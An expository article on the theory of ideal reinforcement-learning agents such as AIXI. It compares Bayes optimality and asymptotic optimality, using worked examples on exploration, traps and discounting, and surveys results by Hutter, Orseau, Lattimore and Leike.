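# Bayes optimality and asymptotic optimality as standards for ideal agents

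## An agent that must learn while it acts, without a second chance

Bayes optimality and asymptotic optimality are two standards for judging an ideal agent, a decision-maker with unlimited computing power that starts out ignorant of its world. Both belong to the theory of general reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward. Much of that theory goes back to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who in 2000 began developing a model of an ideal agent called AIXI.

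With unlimited computing power, chess becomes trivial, because the agent can search the whole game tree. Driving a car or surviving in nature would remain hard because, as Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, even stating the problem precisely is difficult. The agent still has to learn how its world works while its actions already have consequences.

### The cycle of action and reward

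At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The main example in Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) is a robot. Its actions are its motor movements and the data it sends over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The theory doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, but it does require the sets of possible actions and percepts to be finite.

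Three objects describe everything that happens:

- The history h is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far.
- A policy π is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, after every history. For most purposes the agent simply is its policy.
- An environment ν is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the latest action. The letter μ stands for the true environment, the one the agent is really in.

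The setting is general because both rules may depend on the entire history. Most textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the latest percept contains everything relevant to the next decision, as a chess position nearly does. Leike's counterexample is a shopper at the supermarket, who cannot see what is missing at home and has to remember it.

As a simplification, this picture places the agent outside its environment, which it affects only through its actions. That is accurate for a program playing Go but less so for a robot, whose computer is a physical part of the world it acts on.

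### Value, discounting and the effective horizon

The agent's aim is to collect reward over an unlimited future, and a sum of infinitely many rewards may be infinite. The usual remedy is discounting. A reward at step k counts with a weight γₖ, and the weights shrink fast enough that their total is finite. Write Γₜ for the weight that remains from step t onward:

Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + …

The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history h that ends just before step t, is then

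V(π, ν | h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[ γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + … | h ]

where E is the expectation when π picks the actions and ν produces the percepts. Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1 at every step. Without it all values would shrink toward zero as the remaining weight ran out, and late in life a superb policy and a terrible one would look alike.

The most common choice is geometric discounting, γₖ = γᵏ for some fixed γ below 1. Hutter interprets γ as the chance of surviving each cycle. With γ = 0.9, a constant reward of 1 has value 1, and a constant reward of ½ has value ½. Ten steps of zero reward followed by a constant reward of 1 have value 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

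Discounting also determines how far ahead the agent looks. Its effective horizon is the smallest number of steps k for which Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ is at most a chosen tolerance ε, so that rewards beyond it are negligible. Under geometric discounting, the horizon is the same at every age. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it is 459 steps. If the weights fall off as 1/k² instead, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, and for the same tolerance it is about 99 times the number of steps already taken. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, allow growing horizons partly because people also generally become less short-sighted as they age, and partly because the horizon affects whether an asymptotically optimal agent exists.

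### When the agent knows its environment

Suppose someone hands the agent a full description of μ. The best value it can attain from a history h is

V*(μ | h) = the highest V(π, μ | h) over all policies π,

and a policy that attains this after every history is optimal in μ. To find it, the agent works through the tree of possible futures. It averages over percepts, using the probabilities that μ supplies, and takes the maximum over its own actions. The infinite future is no obstacle, because rewards beyond the effective horizon can change the result by at most ε. With finitely many actions and percepts, bounded rewards and a finite total weight, an optimal policy always exists.

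This is planning. It may take an enormous amount of computation, but the right answer is well defined. Hutter even remarks that assuming a completely known environment "has trivialized everything".

### Beliefs about an unknown environment

An agent without a description of μ needs a set of candidates. The largest set that researchers in this field usually consider is the class of computable environments:

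M = { ν : some computer program calculates the probabilities that ν gives }

If the laws of physics are computable, as current theories appear to be, the real world is in M. The class is infinite, but one can list its members, because one can list all programs. (AIXI's official class is slightly larger. It also admits environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, and in which the percepts may at some point stop coming. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, mention the agent's death as one way to read such an ending.)

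A prior w gives each environment ν in the class a weight w(ν), before the agent has seen anything. The weights add up to at most 1. A universal prior is one that gives positive weight to every environment in the class, so that it rules nothing out in advance. The standard example favours simplicity:

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

Here K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν, and each additional bit halves the weight. The length depends on the programming language, which seemed harmless for some time.

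The mixture ξ is the average of all the candidates, weighted by the prior:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), summed over all ν in the class

The expression on the left is the probability of receiving those percepts if the agent takes those actions. ξ has the form of an environment itself, so the agent can plan in it exactly as it would plan in a known one. AIXI is the agent that does this with a universal prior:

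AIXI = a policy π that maximizes V(π, ξ | h) after every history h

The agent learns by conditioning ξ on its history, so it needs no separate learning mechanism. After a history h, the weight of ν is w(ν) multiplied by the probability that ν gave to the percepts in h, and divided by the probability that ξ gave to them. Suppose two environments have equal weight, and a button pays out with probability 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second. A single payout raises the weight of the first from ½ to ⅔. In the version of AIXI where each candidate is a deterministic program, the agent learns by eliminating programs once they become inconsistent with the history, as Hutter (2012) describes in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

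No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute ξ exactly. AIXI is an idealization that people can use to ask what it would mean for a learning agent to act well.

### No second chance

When a program loses a game on the Atari console, a popular test bed for reinforcement learning, the game restarts. No mistake is permanent, so the program needs little caution and can learn which situations are bad by getting into them. Leike contrasts this with a robot that drives off a cliff. The fall may destroy the robot before it can use what it learned. People learn to avoid such things through reflexes and upbringing; in Leike's words, "some mistakes must be avoided without any training examples".

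In the general setting, the environment never resets, so the agent has a single history that only gets longer. Four terms describe what can go wrong or right in that history.

A trap is a part of an environment that the agent cannot leave and where it can get little reward. For example, a household robot that falls down the cellar stairs and cannot climb back up can still tidy the cellar, but not the rest of the house. Hell is the extreme case, a situation with zero reward forever. For a pedestrian, the nearest thing is a fatal accident after stepping into the road at the wrong moment. Heaven is a situation with maximal reward forever. Ordinary life offers only approximations, such as a lifelong pension that covers everything the recipient could want.

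An environment is ergodic if, under any policy, the agent gets from every state to every other state in a finite expected time, so no action can permanently cut it off from any state. A card game with a fresh shuffle before each hand is ergodic if the state is the deal, because every deal eventually recurs however badly someone plays. A weaker condition, called "weakly communicating", requires only that some policy lead from each state to each other state. A town where drivers can always turn round meets this weaker condition but is not ergodic, because a driver who keeps circling one block never reaches the rest of the town.

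Guarantees for practical learning algorithms typically rest on an assumption of this sort. These algorithms visit every state many times and keep what works. The class of computable environments includes the ergodic ones, but also every trap, hell and heaven that a program can describe, and the agent does not know in advance which kind it is in.

### Why the best policy is out of reach

The obvious standard for an agent is the policy that is optimal in μ, which the agent can follow only if it knows μ. For example, an agent might have two buttons and be in one of two environments. Button A always gives a reward of ½. Button B always gives 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second. An agent that knows which environment it is in presses A forever in the first, for a value of ½, and B forever in the second, for a value of 1. An agent that does not know must make its first press without any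 information, so that press is wrong in one of the two environments.

Trying B once does little damage here. With γ = 0.9, an agent that tries B once and then presses the better button from then on has value 0.45 in the first environment, where the optimum is 0.5, and the optimal value of 1 in the second. An agent that never tries B loses nothing in the first environment but loses half of the attainable value in the second, and it never discovers this loss. This is the conflict between exploration, which gives up immediate reward for information, and exploitation, which gives up information for immediate reward.

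Without ergodicity, the damage has no such limit. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) contains the standard example. There are again two environments and two actions, but only the agent's first choice matters. In one environment, action 1 leads to heaven and action 2 to hell, and in the other it is the reverse. An agent that knows which environment it is in has value 1. An agent that always makes the same choice has value 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and an agent that tosses a coin has an expected value of ½ in both. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the agent must choose before it has any evidence and can't reverse the choice afterward.

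So in any interesting class of environments, no agent can do as well from the start as the best policy for the true environment, whichever environment that is. We need another standard for an agent that does not know μ, and there are two main candidates. An agent is Bayes-optimal if no other policy has a higher expected value under its prior, that is, in the mixture ξ. It is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, its value approaches the best value still attainable from the history it has reached.

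AIXI meets the first standard by construction. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that no other agent collects more reward on average across environments, weighted by the universal prior, though AIXI does not collect the most reward in every individual environment.

Hutter's 2000 paper, which introduced AIXI, also contains an early form of the second standard. Hutter proposed to compare AIXI's choices with those of an agent that knows μ, both starting from the history AIXI had produced, and to call AIXI asymptotically optimal if the share of differing choices fell to zero. By this count, choosing the wrong door in the example above is one mistake rather than an endless loss of reward. Hutter thought this was fairer to an agent that had too little information to choose correctly, and expected AIXI to pass the test in every relevant environment. In *Self-Optimizing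 and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter called policies "self-optimizing" if their average value converges to the optimum in every environment of a class, and noted that some classes have no such policy.

The two standards do not pick out the same agent. Hutter conjectured in a later book that AIXI was asymptotically optimal, at least on average over time, in all computable environments. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved the conjecture false, for AIXI and for every other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. In a 2011 paper, Lattimore and Hutter gave the formal definitions of asymptotic optimality now in use, a strong one and a weak one, and investigated whether any agent could satisfy them.

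## Bayes optimality: judging an agent by its own prior

Any prior over a countable class of environments has a mixture ξ, and some policy is best in that mixture. A policy π is Bayes-optimal under the prior w if

V(π, ξ | h) = V*(ξ | h) after every history h.

AIXI is the special case in which w is a universal prior. Several policies can be Bayes-optimal under the same prior, because the agent can take either action when two tie.

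The true environment μ does not appear in this condition, so whether an agent is Bayes-optimal depends only on its prior, discount weights and policy.

### The value of a policy in the mixture

The mixture is an average of environments, and a policy's value in the mixture is the same average of its values in those environments. Leike derives this from the linearity of expectation. Suppose the prior covers only two environments. Drawing percepts from ξ is then equivalent to tossing a weighted coin once, out of the agent's sight, and drawing every percept from whichever environment the coin selects. The expected reward is the reward expected in each environment multiplied by the chance of being in it. With more environments the sum just gets longer:

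V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν), summed over all ν in the class

This is the value at the start of the agent's life. After a history h, the posterior weights w(ν | h) replace the prior weights, and V(π, ν | h) replaces V(π, ν).

In the two-button example, A always gives ½, while B always gives 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second. If the two environments have equal weight and γ = 0.9, pressing A forever has value 0.5 in the mixture. Trying B once and then keeping the better button has an average value of 0.725, from 0.45 in the first environment and 1 in the second. No policy does better, so a Bayes-optimal agent with these beliefs tries B immediately. If the second environment has weight p instead, trying B has value 0.45 + 0.55p, which is more than 0.5 only if p is above 1/11. Below that, the Bayes-optimal agent presses A forever.

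A Bayes-optimal agent explores only when it expects the information to bring enough later reward to make up for what it gives up by exploring. Genewein and colleagues contrast this with exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for novelty whether or not the novelty is useful.

In this example, an agent told which environment it was in would average 0.75, while the best policy without that information averages 0.725. In general, V*(ξ) never exceeds the weighted average of the optimal values in the separate environments.

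A Bayes-optimal agent also has no reason to change its plans. If it uses its posterior to recompute what to do after a history h, it arrives at the actions it had already planned for that case. As Leike notes, this depends on consistent discounting, which the fixed weights γₖ provide.

### Intelligence as a weighted average

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used the same average to define machine intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had collected definitions of intelligence from many academic fields and condensed them into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In symbols, the Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy is

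Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

with the simplicity prior w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)). (The original version has no explicit discounting. Leike and Hutter added it.)

The right-hand side is again V(π, ξ). A Bayes-optimal policy therefore has the highest possible score if the scoring uses the agent's own prior. This is expected, since Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had defined for AIXI.

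Every score lies strictly between 0 and 1, because the class includes an environment that always gives reward 1 and another that always gives reward 0. The lowest score is as hard to reach as the highest, because replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns one task into the other. An agent that reliably avoids reward must therefore understand its environment as well as one that reliably collects it. AIXI is not computable, but computable policies can get arbitrarily close to its score. One such policy is a table of AIXI's actions for a large enough number of initial steps, since discounting makes later rewards negligible.

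Hutter had earlier proved, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, that the Bayes-optimal policy is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This criterion is objective in that it requires no prior, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose that a rival does better than a policy π in one environment. Then the two choose differently after some history. Some computable environment reproduces exactly that history, and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse than π there, so it does not do at least as well as π in every environment.

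Balanced Pareto optimality repairs the test by letting gains in some environments make up for losses in others, at rates that the prior sets. The condition is that for every rival policy π′,

Σ w(ν) · [V(π, ν) − V(π′, ν)] ≥ 0.

By linearity, the sum equals V(π, ξ) − V(π′, ξ), so π passes exactly when no rival has a higher value in the mixture.

The Legg-Hutter score and balanced Pareto optimality still differ slightly from Bayes optimality, because they concern only the value at the start, whereas Bayes optimality applies after every history. But a policy with the highest value at the start must also act optimally after every history it can reach. It can act suboptimally only in situations that its own choices rule out, such as after pressing a button that it never presses.

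These three results are one result stated in different ways, so anyone who distrusts the prior has the same reason to distrust all three. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, limits the "precise sense in which AIXI is optimal" to expected reward under the universal prior. This makes AIXI, by definition, the upper bound of the Legg-Hutter score. A specialized algorithm such as a large neural network may well beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is sure to do better only as the set of tasks grows toward all computable ones, and only if it gets the same training data.

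They also acknowledge that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in this one. One could restrict the average to tasks of human interest, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance across many environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to justify giving simple environments more weight.

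### The argument from coherence

The usual argument that an agent should average over a prior comes from decision theory. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles with known probabilities obey certain axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem does not assume known probabilities. Under his axioms, a person's preferences determine both the utilities and the probabilities.

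Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter adapted this approach to reinforcement learning in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011). In that setting, the rewards already supply the utilities, so only the probabilities are missing. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that their axioms are conditions on the agent, not on its goals. Sunehag and Hutter give the fullest version in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (2015).

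They begin with simple bets. Write (3, −1) for a bet that wins 3 if it rains tomorrow and loses 1 if it doesn't. A strictly rational agent satisfies four conditions:

- For every bet, it is willing to accept, to reject, or to do either.
- It is willing to accept a bet exactly when it is willing to reject the reverse bet, here (−3, 1).
- If it accepts two bets, it also accepts their sum and any positive multiple of either.
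- It always accepts a bet that wins whatever happens.

They prove from these conditions that the agent acts as if it had a probability for each outcome, accepting every bet with a positive expected payoff and rejecting every bet with a negative one. For example, an agent that is indifferent between accepting and rejecting (3, −1) must have a probability of ¼ for rain, so it must accept (4, −1) and reject (2, −1). In the proof, they represent each bet as a point in space. The acceptable bets fill one side of a flat surface through the origin, the unacceptable bets fill the other side, and the tilt of the surface gives the probabilities.

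To extend the argument from bets to behaviour, suppose the agent chooses a policy for its next T steps. Each possible history has a definite total discounted reward, which serves as the payoff, and the agent's beliefs give each history a probability under each policy. The agent prefers one option to another if it would accept the difference between them as a bet. It therefore chooses the policy with the highest expected value, which makes it Bayes-optimal under the prior that represents its beliefs.

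This does rule out some behaviour. Some learning algorithms have phases of pure exploration, when they pick whichever option is most uncertain. If one option gives a reward between 0 and 0.3 and another gives a reward between 0.7 and 0.8, such an algorithm may choose the first, although its best case is worse than the other's worst case. Sunehag and Hutter reasonably call this irrational.

The axioms themselves are less secure, and philosophers have argued most about completeness, the first condition on the list. The standard defence of such axioms is the money pump, an argument meant to show that an otherwise rational agent who violates an axiom will pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices were coming. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each exchange and end up back where they started with less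 money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson examines whether such arguments can establish all of expected utility theory.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies in *there are no coherence theorems* that such arguments are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions about how agents choose. Savage's theorem is a theorem, but it only links the axioms to expected utility and gives no reason to obey them. Thornley also thinks the money-pump argument for completeness depends on an assumption that is probably false.

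An agent might have no preference between a holiday and a painting, and still have none if the holiday came with a small fee. It could swap the holiday for the painting, then the painting for the holiday with the fee, and end up worse off. But it can avoid this by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse. Its preferences are incomplete, so no prior and set of utilities represents them, yet nobody can drain its money in this way. The agents in this theory have complete preferences over histories, because every history has a numerical value. For them the objection applies to beliefs, since an agent could decline to assign a single probability to an event such as rain.

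Sunehag and Hutter themselves relax the symmetry condition. They consider the strict axioms appropriate for an agent that can plan its entire life in advance, which few agents can do. An agent that must decide step by step may learn the outcome of a bet only by accepting it, and what it learns early can help it earn more later. They therefore allow an agent to accept either a bet or its reverse, but never both at once, so it avoids a certain loss. The resulting optimistic agent has a set of probability assignments instead of one, and it accepts a bet if any of them makes the expected payoff positive. Offered a return between 0.2 and 0.85 or one between 0.7 and 0.8, it may choose the first because the upper end is higher. An agent with uniform beliefs over each range expects 0.525 from the first and 0.75 from the second, so it must choose the second.

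Even if we accept every axiom, the argument shows only that a coherent agent has some prior, and places almost no limit on which one. An agent with a dogmatic prior, which expects hell if it ever leaves one fixed policy, is still coherent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites such a prior as a notable example of how AIXI can fail to ever act optimally in its true environment.

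### Traps

A better argument for Bayes optimality is that the definition still works in my-way-or-nothing environments like Hutter's choice between heaven and hell. No policy is best in both environments, but some policy is always best in their mixture. If action 1 leads to heaven with probability 0.6, the Bayes-optimal agent takes it. If the two environments are equally probable, both actions are equally good.

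Sunehag and Hutter argue that this kind of rationality has to supplement any guarantee about eventual performance. If an agent can lose all its prospects, it can satisfy some of those guarantees by destroying itself, because it then makes no further mistakes. A Bayes-optimal agent cannot meet its standard this way, because it counts the lost reward before it acts. They concede that acting rationally does not prevent disaster either, "since nothing can".

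However, Bayes optimality does not make an agent safe in dangerous environments, even though the definition works there. Suppose one door leads to a reward of ½ forever, and the agent believes that a second door leads to heaven with probability 0.6 and otherwise to hell. The second door has the higher expected value, so a Bayes-optimal agent goes through it and accepts a 40 percent chance of permanent ruin. If its probability for heaven were 0.4, it would take the first door. Unless its other experience bears on the question, the agent has only its prior to go on, and by the time it finds out that the prior was wrong, it is too late to use the information. Anyone who wants a cautious agent has to build the caution into the prior or the rewards.

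### A verdict at every step

Bayes optimality also applies to every action. An agent can waste its first million steps and still meet a standard that concerns only the limit. But with γ = 0.9, the first 44 steps carry 99 percent of the total weight, so almost none remains by the time this agent starts to act well. Under Bayes optimality, the agent fails the standard at its first wasted step, and the loss in expected value measures how bad a mistake is. In the example with equal weights, pressing A forever instead of trying B lowers expected value by 0.225.

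But it measures the loss the agent should expect given its beliefs, which may be very different from the loss the agent actually suffers. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example simple enough to work through by hand.

### An agent that stops exploring

There are two actions, and time starts at step 0. Action 0 always pays ½. Action 1 pays 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from step i onward, or else it never pays at all. Call these environments ν₀, ν₁, ν₂ and so on, and call the one in which action 1 never pays ν∞. The agent discounts with γ = 0.9, and its prior is

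w(ν∞) = ½ and w(νᵢ) = 1 / (2(i + 1)(i + 2)).

The weights of all the νᵢ add up to the other half. The first of them, ν₀, has weight ¼.

An agent that always takes action 0 has value 0.5. Compare an agent that tries action 1 at step 0, keeps taking it if it pays, and otherwise goes back to action 0 for good. With probability ¼ it gets a reward of 1 forever. With probability ¾ it gets nothing at first and ½ afterwards, which is worth 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45. Its value is therefore

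0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.45 = 0.5875.

Finding the Bayes-optimal policy would take more work, and in larger classes it is usually infeasible. But a policy worth less than 0.5875 can't be Bayes-optimal, so a Bayes-optimal agent must try action 1 at some point.

Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every environment from ν₀ to ν₁₀₀. Those from ν₁₀₁ onward had a combined prior weight of 1/204, against 102/204 for ν∞. The posterior probability that action 1 never pays is therefore 102/103.

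Should the agent ever try again? Suppose that it does, at some later step n. If action 1 never pays, the agent loses at least one reward of ½, and its value from step n is at most 0.45. If action 1 does pay at some time, the value is certainly no more than 1. So the value of trying again is at most

(102/103) · 0.45 + (1/103) · 1 ≈ 0.455,

while staying with action 0 is worth 0.5. Waiting doesn't help, because action 0 pays ½ in every environment and so gives the agent no new evidence. Its posterior stays where it is, the same bound holds at every later step, and the agent never tries action 1 again.

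The choice of step 100 is arbitrary. The bound falls below 0.5 once the probability that action 1 will ever yield a reward is less than 1/11, the same threshold as for the two buttons, and a failed try at step 9 already lowers that probability to 1/12. A more patient agent still stops trying action 1, but later. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is 1/101, and a failed try at step 99 or later is enough to bring the probability below it.

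Suppose the true environment is ν₁₅₀. At step 101 the agent's decision to give up seems almost harmless. The best policy from there would take action 0 for 49 more steps and then switch, and it would be worth only about 0.503 because the switch is so far away. At step 140 the best policy would be worth 0.67. From step 150 on it would be worth 1, while the agent still collects ½. The agent then loses half of the attainable reward at every step, forever, although a single try would end the loss.

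The agent is still Bayes-optimal. Its posterior weight for ν₁₅₀ is about 1 in 23,000, and at step 150 it assigns a probability of 0.3 percent to action 1 having started to give reward. Trying action 1 once more at that point, and returning to action 0 if that failed, would have an expected value of about 0.452, which is less than the ½ the agent expects, and receives, from action 0. Leike shows more generally that a Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, but that the agent learns nothing from this about actions it doesn't take.

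The agent would look defective only in hindsight, to someone who knows that action 1 starts giving rewards at step 150. The agent had no easy way to find this out, because the change might equally have come at step 151 or step 10,000. To be sure of catching it, an agent would have to keep trying action 1 forever, losing half a reward with each failure. That is the only loss in this example. Where a try can also be fatal, the case for stopping is much stronger, and Cohen and colleagues write that when an AIXI gives up exploring because of the risk, this "seems like reasonable behavior".

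## Asymptotic optimality: judging an agent by where it ends up

In the environment ν₁₅₀, the Bayes-optimal agent that gave up on action 1 receives a reward of ½ at every step, although trying action 1 once would reveal a reward of 1. This agent is not asymptotically optimal, whatever its prior and however sensible its reasons for giving up, because asymptotic optimality depends only on how the agent's value compares, in the long run, with the best value it could still attain.

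### The strong and the weak definition

Write hₜ for the history before step t, and Δₜ for the value that an agent gives up from that point on by following its own policy π instead of the best one:

Δₜ = V*(μ | hₜ) − V(π, μ | hₜ)

Lattimore and Hutter defined two versions of the standard in terms of this gap. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, for every μ in the class,

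Δₜ → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, for every μ in the class,

(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n → 0 as n → ∞, with probability 1.

The strong definition requires a single policy for which, in every environment in the class, the gap is certain to shrink to zero along the history that the policy produces there.

- *One policy.* We have to fix the policy before we know the environment. Otherwise the condition would be trivial, since every environment has an optimal policy of its own.
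- *Every environment.* One failure is enough, however improbable the environment seemed. The agent above fails because of ν₁₅₀, which had a prior weight of about 1 in 46,000. But the environments have no common deadline. The same agent may need ten steps to do well in one of them and ten billion in another.
- *Probability 1.* The agent may have no chance at all of ending up with a lasting gap, not even a chance of 1 percent.
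- *The history that the policy produces.* V* is the best value attainable from where the agent now stands, so rewards it has already lost don't count. Hutter's older "self-optimizing" property requires the gap to vanish along every infinite history, including those the policy would never produce, which makes it much harder to satisfy.

The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the share of the agent's time they take up shrinks to zero. Leike adds a version "in mean", which requires the expected gap to go to zero and so allows serious mistakes as long as their probability goes to zero. The strong version implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other.

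### What each version requires of a gambler

The two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, is a standard toy problem. Suppose that the left arm gives reward 1 with probability 2/3 and the right arm gives reward 1 with probability 1/3, and that the class also contains the same bandit with the arms swapped. The best attainable value is 2/3 after every history, because no pull affects the probabilities of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a single wrong pull at the present step lowers the value by 1/30, and pulling the wrong arm forever lowers it by 1/3.

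A sensible gambler might try each arm ten times and then keep the one with the better record, tossing a coin if they tie. This strategy picks the wrong arm about 6.5 percent of the time. When that happens, the gap stays at 1/3 forever, so the gambler fails both versions. A longer trial of fixed length makes the error less likely but never impossible.

To be certain of ending up with the better arm, the gambler has to keep going back to the one that looks worse. Suppose it does this at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and otherwise pulls the arm with the better record. Both arms then get infinitely many pulls, so the records are certain to rank them correctly eventually, and after that the only wrong pulls are the scheduled ones. The first million steps include 20 of these, and each adds at most 1/3 to the running sum of the gaps, so together they contribute less than 0.00001 to the average.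 The gambler therefore meets the weak version of asymptotic optimality, but it fails the strong one because the gap is at least 1/30 at every power of two, however late.

The gambler could instead explore at random, pulling the worse-looking arm at step t with probability 1/t. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, it is certain to keep doing this forever, though only about 14 times in the first million steps. The gap is an expectation taken before the gambler makes its random choice. Once the better arm has the better record, the gap at step 1,000 is about 0.0003, and it keeps falling toward zero. This gambler therefore meets the strong version even though it never stops pulling the worse arm occasionally.

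### The case for the standard

Leike argues for asymptotic optimality by eliminating the alternatives. No agent can match the true environment's optimal policy from the start. Every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Bayes optimality and the Legg-Hutter score both depend on the prior. Asymptotic optimality avoids all three problems. Some agents achieve it, many policies fail it (such as pressing one button forever), and its definition contains no prior. Leike concludes that it is the only notion of optimality for general reinforcement learning that is both objective and nontrivial.

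Calling this standard "objective" is a slight overstatement, because someone still has to choose the class of environments and the discount weights. But the choice of class is much less arbitrary than the choice of prior. The same environment can have very different program lengths, and so very different prior weights, in two programming languages, but the set of computable environments is the same in both. Some of the asymptotically optimal agents below also use a prior internally, but their guarantees hold for any prior that gives every environment in the class some weight.

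An argument by elimination shows only that the alternatives are worse. Leike recommends taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt" and leaves open what a good criterion for general reinforcement learning would be.

### Which agents meet it

Orseau proved that neither AIXI nor any other Bayes-optimal agent is asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Like the agent that gave up on action 1, such an agent eventually stops exploring and misses any later change that only exploration would reveal. In Orseau's example, it then falls short of the optimal value by half of the full range forever.

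Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy, Bayesian or not, is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of computable environments, for any computable discount weights. Their proof starts with an environment that has two actions, "up", which always gives a reward of 0.5, and "down", which always gives 0. With γ = 0.9, starting a run of three downs cuts the agent's value from 0.5 to about 0.36, so a strongly optimal agent must at some point make its last such run. A second environment is identical up to that point, but any later run of three downs unlocks a reward of 1 for every further down. Because the agent is deterministic, it produces the same history in both environments and never unlocks the reward. Its value stays at 0.5 or below, while three downs followed by the reward would be worth about 0.73.

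A randomized agent can avoid this. If it chooses down at step t with probability one over the cube root of t, it makes three downs in a row with probability roughly 1/t, so it keeps making such runs forever, while the gap in the first environment shrinks to zero. But the agent has to make a fresh random choice at every step. If it committed to a full run after the first down, the gap would jump to almost 0.1 each time.

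This is why Thompson sampling, a popular way to explore, falls short of the strong version. It draws one environment at random from the posterior, follows the optimal policy for that environment for an effective horizon, and then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) states the positive result in its title, and Leike's thesis contains the proof that the expected gap goes to zero in every environment of any countable class. Leike also gives an example in which Thompson sampling is infinitely often halfway through a pointless detour that it will certainly complete. With γ = 0.9, the gap at those moments is at least 0.045.

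The agent Inq, which also chooses at random, does meet the strong version. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents this result, and Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes Inq as the first universal agent proved to be strongly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore's BayesExp follows the Bayes-optimal policy but explores for a whole effective horizon whenever it expects to learn enough. It meets the weak version if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

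All of these agents reason with explicit models of their environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that instead directly predicts how much reward will follow each action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but picks one at random at a small fixed rate. Kim and Lee prove that its gap eventually stays below any tolerance ε chosen in advance. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the random choices can make up at most one step in a thousand. Because this rate never falls, the proof doesn't show that the gap shrinks to zero. The proof also assumes that the agent's possible predictors include the correct one, which is demanding because the correct predictions depend on how the agent will behave.

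Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic computer program can meet even the weak version in the class of all computable environments. An environment can run a copy of the program, compute the agent's next action, and reward only the other actions. They don't think this is very worrying in practice, because such an environment is about as complex as the agent itself and the world is not usually adversarial in this way.

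More surprisingly, far-sightedness can prevent any deterministic policy from being weakly optimal. Under geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent that starts a burst of random actions at step t with probability 1/t and continues it for about log t steps. The bursts grow long enough to reveal anything within the agent's effective horizon, yet they take up only about a hundred of the first million steps. Under the discount weights 1/(k(k + 1)), however, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal. The horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, so an agent at step t may have to explore until step 2t to discover something that matters to it. By then, the exploration has taken up half its life, so the average gap cannot settle at zero.

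### What the standard leaves unconstrained

No finite stretch of behaviour can violate asymptotic optimality. With geometric discounting, an agent could act at random for a million steps and then start an asymptotically optimal policy as if it had just been switched on. The environment from that point on is itself computable, so the guarantee still holds. The random phase could have any finite length, even one longer than the working life of a machine.

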